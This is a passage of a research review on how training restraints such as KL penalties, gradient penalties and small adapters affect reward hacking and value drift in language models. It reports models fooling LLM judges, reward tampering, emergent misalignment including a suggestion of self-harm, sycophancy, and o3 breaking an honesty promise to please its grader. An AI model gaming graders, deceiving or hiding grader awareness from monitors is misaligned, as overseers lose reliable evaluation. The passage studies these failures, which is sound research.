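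### A collapse without the penalty

One run in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) shows that on-policy data can fail to keep a model close to its starting point, even alongside other kinds of implicit conservatism. The task was to describe an object in an image so that a listener could find it. Wright and Suhr trained Molmo-7B, a model that handles images and text, on its own descriptions. A second model estimated where a person would look after each word. This run rewarded the words up to the point where the estimated gaze reached the object, and it also rewarded stopping.

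Training with a KL coefficient of 0.02 shortened the average description from 15.4 words to 4.2, while people's descriptions averaged 3.4. Without the KL penalty, the reward rose higher late in training, but the average description shrank to one or two tokens and overall performance got worse.

The run collapsed despite a rank-8 adapter, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a bonus for varied output. Training on fresh samples may even have allowed the collapse. If the model sometimes writes a slightly shorter description and gets a higher reward for it, shorter descriptions become normal, and still shorter ones then appear among the samples. The model then moves steadily away from its starting point in small steps.

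Wright and Suhr conclude that the penalty is necessary to reduce reward hacking. Their comparison supports this for one reward function in their setup, but it does not rule out other remedies.

### Penalising the gradient

One such remedy is to penalise the size of the gradient. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the KL term with a penalty on the squared length of the policy gradient:

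$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the average reward and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward. To estimate its effect, the training code shifts the weights slightly along the gradient, computes the gradient again and compares the two gradients. This needs no frozen copy of the initial model. In one experiment, it raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

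The argument for the method is that many exploits are fragile. If two responses mean nearly the same thing, their true rewards should be similar, so a reward model that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one. A policy at a sharp peak of the reward is more likely to produce such pairs, so keeping the policy in flat regions should keep it where the reward model is accurate. The proof covers only policies with continuous actions and Gaussian noise, whereas text is discrete and the distance between two responses has no obvious definition.

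The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in every comparison in the table. The chat rows give win rates against reference answers, and the other rows give accuracy on GSM8K, all as percentages.

| Task and model size | KL penalty | KL penalty with reference resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5 billion | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Chat, 1.5 billion | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Chat, 3 billion | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
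| GSM8K with a rule, 0.5 billion | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
| GSM8K with a rule, 1.5 billion | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |
| GSM8K with a model as judge, 0.5 billion | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| GSM8K with a model as judge, 1.5 billion | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |

The advantage was largest when a language model judged the answers, which was also where models trained without a penalty had learned to fool the judge. In those runs, the gradient norm rose as the reward hacking began, so a rising norm might serve as a warning sign that needs no reference policy.

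The same idea may explain why resetting the reference helps. On a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. No KL coefficient in the sweep matched the resets, though a smaller one should have if resets worked only by letting the model move further from its initial version. After each reset, the gradient grew, then shrank once the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's error fell with it. Resets made little difference to DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

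The paper warns that the gradient penalty could also lead a model into a flat region where the reward is wrong, although its experiments found no example. The penalty also doesn't limit KL divergence from the initial model. The experiments measured performance on the task being trained, so they support using the gradient penalty instead of the KL penalty to defend against reward hacking, but they don't show whether the model would keep its old abilities.

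## Value drift in models that stay capable

Nearly every experiment on implicit conservatism measures abilities such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The results apply to honesty or refusals only if models lose values the way they lose skills. They might, because chat models learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and new training could overwrite that behaviour as it overwrites arithmetic. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) describes such forgetting as a partial explanation for broad misbehaviour after narrow training. But a model's values can also change while its abilities and average KL divergence barely change.

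### Equal averages, different models

An average KL divergence can be small even when a model's behavior changes greatly on rare prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten thousand is a certain kind of dangerous request, and training raises the model's compliance rate on these prompts from 0.1% to 99.9% but changes no other responses. The reverse KL is about 6.9 nats on those prompts but only 0.00069 nats averaged over all prompts. With $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty on this average would reduce the reward by only 0.00007, and scores on ordinary benchmarks would not change.

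If training instead spreads the same divergence evenly over all prompts, and each prompt has a harmful response with a starting probability of 0.1%, that probability can rise to only about 0.24%. The two models have the same average KL divergence, but one has completely reversed its behaviour on a dangerous kind of request.

Random testing would probably miss the reversal. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests for broad misalignment with 240 prompts. A developer who drew 240 prompts at random would have a 98% chance of including no request of the affected kind. A few well-chosen prompts would reveal the reversal, but the developer would have to know which kind of request to test.

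### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known case of unintended value drift is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Kaczér and colleagues credit its discovery to Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and one suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. The effect was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o. Other researchers later produced the effect with data that looks much less harmful, including examples of unpopular aesthetic tastes.

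Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of 5,400 examples each, covering code, law, medicine and security. Each dataset had a sound version and a subtly harmful one. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category. For the initial model, 0.1% of answers were misaligned and 1.1% were incoherent.

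| Field | Misaligned, sound data | Misaligned, harmful data | Incoherent, sound data | Incoherent, harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.3 | 4.0 | 10.7 | 19.0 |
| Law | 0.3 | 25.3 | 5.5 | 22.7 |
| Medicine | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.7 | 11.2 |
| Security | 0.1 | 26.3 | 9.6 | 19.4 |

Many more of these models' answers became incoherent, so the models lost some of their abilities. But the loss of coherence poorly predicted the change in values. The models trained on harmful code and harmful security advice were about equally incoherent, yet the security model gave more than six times as many misaligned answers. The model trained on sound code was almost as incoherent as the one trained on harmful medical advice, but gave misaligned answers one fifteenth as often.

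Training on the sound code still had some effect on values. Misaligned answers rose from 0.1% to 1.3% on general questions and from 3.0% to 14.6% on held-out coding questions. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work, including a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues that found ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour. The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues is a stronger example, because training meant to make the models safer more than halved one model's refusal rate.

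### Low rank and gentler schedules

A small adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues report that other researchers induced it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters with rank-one adapters in only a few layers. Limiting an adapter's rank does not limit the size of the weight change, and rank-one experiments usually scale that change up by a large factor. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust emergent misalignment is, follows earlier work in setting $\alpha$ to 256 for its rank-one adapter, and it uses 64 for its rank-32 adapter. The standard LoRA formula scales the weight change by $\alpha$ divided by the rank, which gives a factor of 256 for the rank-one adapter and 2 for the rank-32 adapter.

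There is less evidence about learning rates. Rofin and colleagues found that models trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities at the same training loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a similar benefit to values by varying the learning schedule on one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping that some schedules would lead to a different solution. They did not find strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This was only one task, but developers should not assume that a schedule that protects benchmark scores also protects values.

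Training for fewer steps may still help, as it did in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. Kaczér and colleagues trained their adapters at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, and their main comparisons do not show how much misalignment a lower rate would have caused.

### When the smallest change is the broad one

Methods that favour small weight changes might even encourage emergent misalignment. To explain why this misalignment occurs, Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in only one field, and is a more stable solution.

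A toy model with two adjustable weights shows how this can happen. Let the change in a model's behaviour on a prompt be

$$w_1 a + w_2 b$$

where $a$ measures a feature that all requests share and $b$ measures a feature specific to code. Let $a = 2$ on every prompt, and let $b = 1$ on code prompts and 0 elsewhere. Both weights start at zero, and the training data requires a change of 1 on code prompts.

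| Solution | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Size of weight change | Change on code | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.8 |

With a squared loss, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest solution. This solution changes behaviour on unrelated prompts 80% as much as on code. A penalty on squared weight change would also favour it over the narrow solution, which changes behaviour less on unrelated prompts. A KL penalty would favour the narrow solution if applied to other prompts, but not if applied only to the code prompts, where both solutions produce the same behaviour.

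Real networks are far more complicated, but Zhang and colleagues found evidence consistent with this picture. They compared a model's internal activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, and the shifts on training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with those on evaluation prompts. They also found that the original model's activations on an evaluation prompt could help predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. Because the misalignment was uneven, such predictions might help a developer choose which prompts to test.

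### Defences during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared five kinds of defence that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models:

- The KL penalty compares the trained model with the original on the fine-tuning data, with a coefficient of 0.1.
- The activation penalty, LDIFS, charges for squared distance between the two models' internal activations on the same data.
- Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to a trait. Adding an "evil" direction during training reduces the pressure on the weights to move that way themselves, and the developer removes it afterwards.
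- Inoculation prompting has a similar aim but uses an instruction to misbehave, which the model sees only during training.
- Mixed-in data adds ordinary, harmless conversations, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning set.

The mixed-in data came in four versions. The first used random examples from a public dataset. The second used the same kind of prompts, but the original model wrote the replies. The third used examples whose answers were much less likely under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one. Many of these were refusals, which made the trained model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the fourth version used the same selection but excluded refusals. The misaligned models used for selection had not trained on the dataset that the defence was meant to handle.

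The first three percentage columns in the table are averages over the four harmful datasets. The column for the trained field shows how well the model learned the behaviour in the data, so a high figure means the defence did not obstruct learning. The last two columns give accuracy on two harmless tasks: algebra puzzles in which the arithmetic symbols have swapped meanings, and questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer in the required form.

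| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained field | Hardest algebra puzzles | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Activation penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
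| Random data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 40.9 |
| Original model's replies | 1.9 | 14.5 | 36.6 | – | – |
| Selected data, with refusals | 2.3 | 17.0 | 36.4 | 37.4 | 42.5 |
| Selected data, without refusals | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 38.5 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty removed 92% of the misaligned answers to general questions and kept the answers coherent, even though the training code computed it only on the narrow data. Part of this protection may come from learning less, because the model picked up the behaviour in the data only about half as often as without a defence. The selected data without refusals removed 95% of the misalignment without reducing how often the model picked up that behaviour, but it led to many more incoherent answers than the KL penalty did.

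These results suggest that replaying conversations preserves a chat model's dispositions, though replaying pretraining text may not. Replies from the original model preserved them about as well as randomly chosen replies from the public dataset and led to fewer incoherent answers.

The activation penalty had almost no effect on misalignment, though a larger coefficient might have worked better. Its failure is not surprising, because Shenfeld and colleagues had found that changes in activations predicted forgetting poorly. The five defences do not include a penalty on weight changes, such as LaLoRA's. The toy model gives a reason to test whether such a penalty preserves values before relying on it.

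How much the KL penalty hinders learning is harder to judge. It prevented the model from learning any of the three kinds of algebra puzzle with swapped symbols, but it did no harm on Faroese, which is closer to a task a customer might have. The printed loss does not fully explain the failure on algebra. Suppose the correct token starts at a probability of one in a million. At a coefficient of 0.1, the best trade-off between the supervised loss and the penalty on that token would raise its probability to about 69% with a reverse KL and 91% with a forward KL. Either the training code weighted the penalty more heavily than the formula suggests or training stopped well short of the optimum, so a better-tuned penalty might have allowed the model to learn.

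Kaczér and colleagues ran one small test with reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO. Without a KL penalty, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. A KL coefficient of 0.1 lowered the final accuracy to 87.7%, while mixing in 5% ordinary conversations raised it slightly to 91.3%. Persona vectors, the most effective defence against misalignment in supervised training, stopped the model from improving at all. The test measured only accuracy in mathematics, so it shows how each defence affects learning in reinforcement learning but not how well it prevents misalignment.

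Protection against value drift in one training run may not last through the next. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues also found a KL penalty effective against emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment became general after a little further training without the penalty.

### Siding with the grader

A model's aims can change while it becomes more capable over a long run of reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for one such change, reward-seeking, in OpenAI's o3. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader, the process that scores a model's outputs, will reward. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The KL divergence between their outputs would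 then be zero, so a penalty based on outputs could not favour one over the other.

To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader.

1. **Write two fictional worlds.** In one, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. For each party's preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks.

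2. **Train a copy of the model on each world.** Each copy trained for one epoch with a rank-32 adapter. The documents described what the parties preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies could not simply imitate an example.

3. **Compare what the copies do.** If the copies follow the grader's preference in both worlds, the model is reward-seeking.

The opposing preference is essential because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. A model that used the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to please users. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right target for each version.

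They then applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents instead put users, leadership and the law in conflict with one another.

The largest effect was on honesty. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

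| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two worlds grew from 16 points to 78. At the late checkpoint, the 87% rate was close to the rate before any document training. At the early checkpoint, both kinds of document lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. The gap is therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

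These checkpoints come from a single run and differ in the amount of training, not the KL coefficient, so the increase cannot show what happens without a KL penalty or that a penalty fails. It does weaken the case for relying on on-policy data to protect values, because the shift occurred even though reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result by applying the method to Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such shift. Olmo 3's developers had removed the KL term from that training, so training without a penalty does not necessarily produce reward-seeking. But Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many other ways, including their training tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a penalty.

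Other training can increase reward-seeking too. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Models may also learn to cheat without anyone intending it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four games with loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes.

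### Traits that rise with the reward

A trait can become more common during reinforcement learning even if the reward does not depend on it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s(y)$ be the amount of a trait in a response, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not. Let $\omega(y)$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average amount of the trait is then

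$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where the covariance is over responses from the model before the update. The trait becomes more common if the responses that gain probability tend to have more of it.

For example, suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt are correct, and 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones flatter the user, so half of all responses are flattering. If training doubles the probability of every correct response and removes the wrong ones, 60% of responses will be flattering, although the reward depended only on correctness. The resulting policy is also the fully correct policy nearest to the initial model. An explicit KL penalty reduces the increase in flattery but does not reverse it. With a reward of 1 for a correct response, the optimal policy flatters 55% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and almost 60% at $\beta = 0.1$.

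Staying close to the starting point does limit such changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|\Delta T|$ is at most the standard deviation of $\omega$ times that of $s$. The variance of $\omega$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, so a penalty on that divergence bounds the change in every trait. The bound is loose for rare traits. If $\omega$ has a standard deviation of 1, the bound allows a trait present in one response in a million to become about a thousand times as common in a single update.

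Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward was based only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured sycophancy as the model's tendency to switch towards a wrong answer when the user suggested it. The sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the measured change over 100 updates.

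The equation holds by algebra, so this match mainly shows that a modest number of samples can estimate the covariance well. Computing $\omega$ also requires the updated model, so the method can attribute a change in a trait to particular updates but cannot by itself forecast the change before training.

### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces another mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The forum post *Physics of RL* presents a hypothesis about one possible pressure, namely that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

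A simplified calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose that each success adds the same amount to the log-odds of the strategy that produced it, and that the whole run adds 20 nats to a strategy that works everywhere. Satisfying the grader is such a strategy, but it starts out a million times less likely than a trick that works in only one environment. With one environment, both strategies gain 20 nats, so the trick remains a million times more likely. With two environments, the trick for each gains only 10 nats, and the grader strategy ends up with about 2% of the two strategies' combined probability in each environment. With ten environments, each trick gains 2 nats, and the grader strategy's share rises to more than 98%.

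*Physics of RL* reports the same kind of trade-off in a toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training must be for it to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. In practice, a model might never sample a strategy with an initial probability of one in a million, in which case training could not reinforce it.

The hypothesis is about how varied training is, so it leaves open whether a KL penalty would stop reward-seeking from spreading. A penalty on the model's written reasoning could discourage it from writing about the grader. But Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8 that used a monitor of the model's activations. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the model never wrote about being graded. A penalty on outputs would have little effect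 on awareness that doesn't change those outputs.

### Which restraints researchers have tested on values

Researchers have directly tested whether some of the factors that keep a fine-tuned model close to its starting point also preserve its dispositions, but the evidence for other factors comes only from rewards, benchmarks or measures of divergence.

| Source of conservatism | Test of values | Result |
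|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | General questions after narrow training (Kaczér and colleagues) | Misaligned answers fell from 18.8% to 1.6% |
| Mixed-in conversations | The same questions | Fell to between 1.0% and 2.3% |
| SFT anchor | Refusals after DPO (Razin and colleagues) | Prevented the drop in refusals |
| Early stopping | Harmful dispositions after training on insecure code (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Avoided most of the change, but not under adversarial prompts |
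| Small or adaptive learning rates | TruthfulQA (Prashant and colleagues); broad alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | A smaller fall on TruthfulQA; no clear gain in alignment at equal training loss |
| Low-rank adapters | Emergent misalignment | Occurred even at rank one |
| On-policy data | Two safety tests within a wider average (Chen and colleagues); reward-seeking in o3 | Little average loss, but reward-seeking rose |
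| Margin caps, clipping, gradient penalties | None | – |

TruthfulQA is a weak test of values because a model can repeat a falsehood out of ignorance rather than dishonesty. Chen and colleagues' average also combines safety with other abilities, so a gain in mathematics could offset a loss of safety. Only the KL penalty and the mixed-in conversations were evaluated with the same test of values on the same models, and mixing in conversations can work without a reference policy in the loss.
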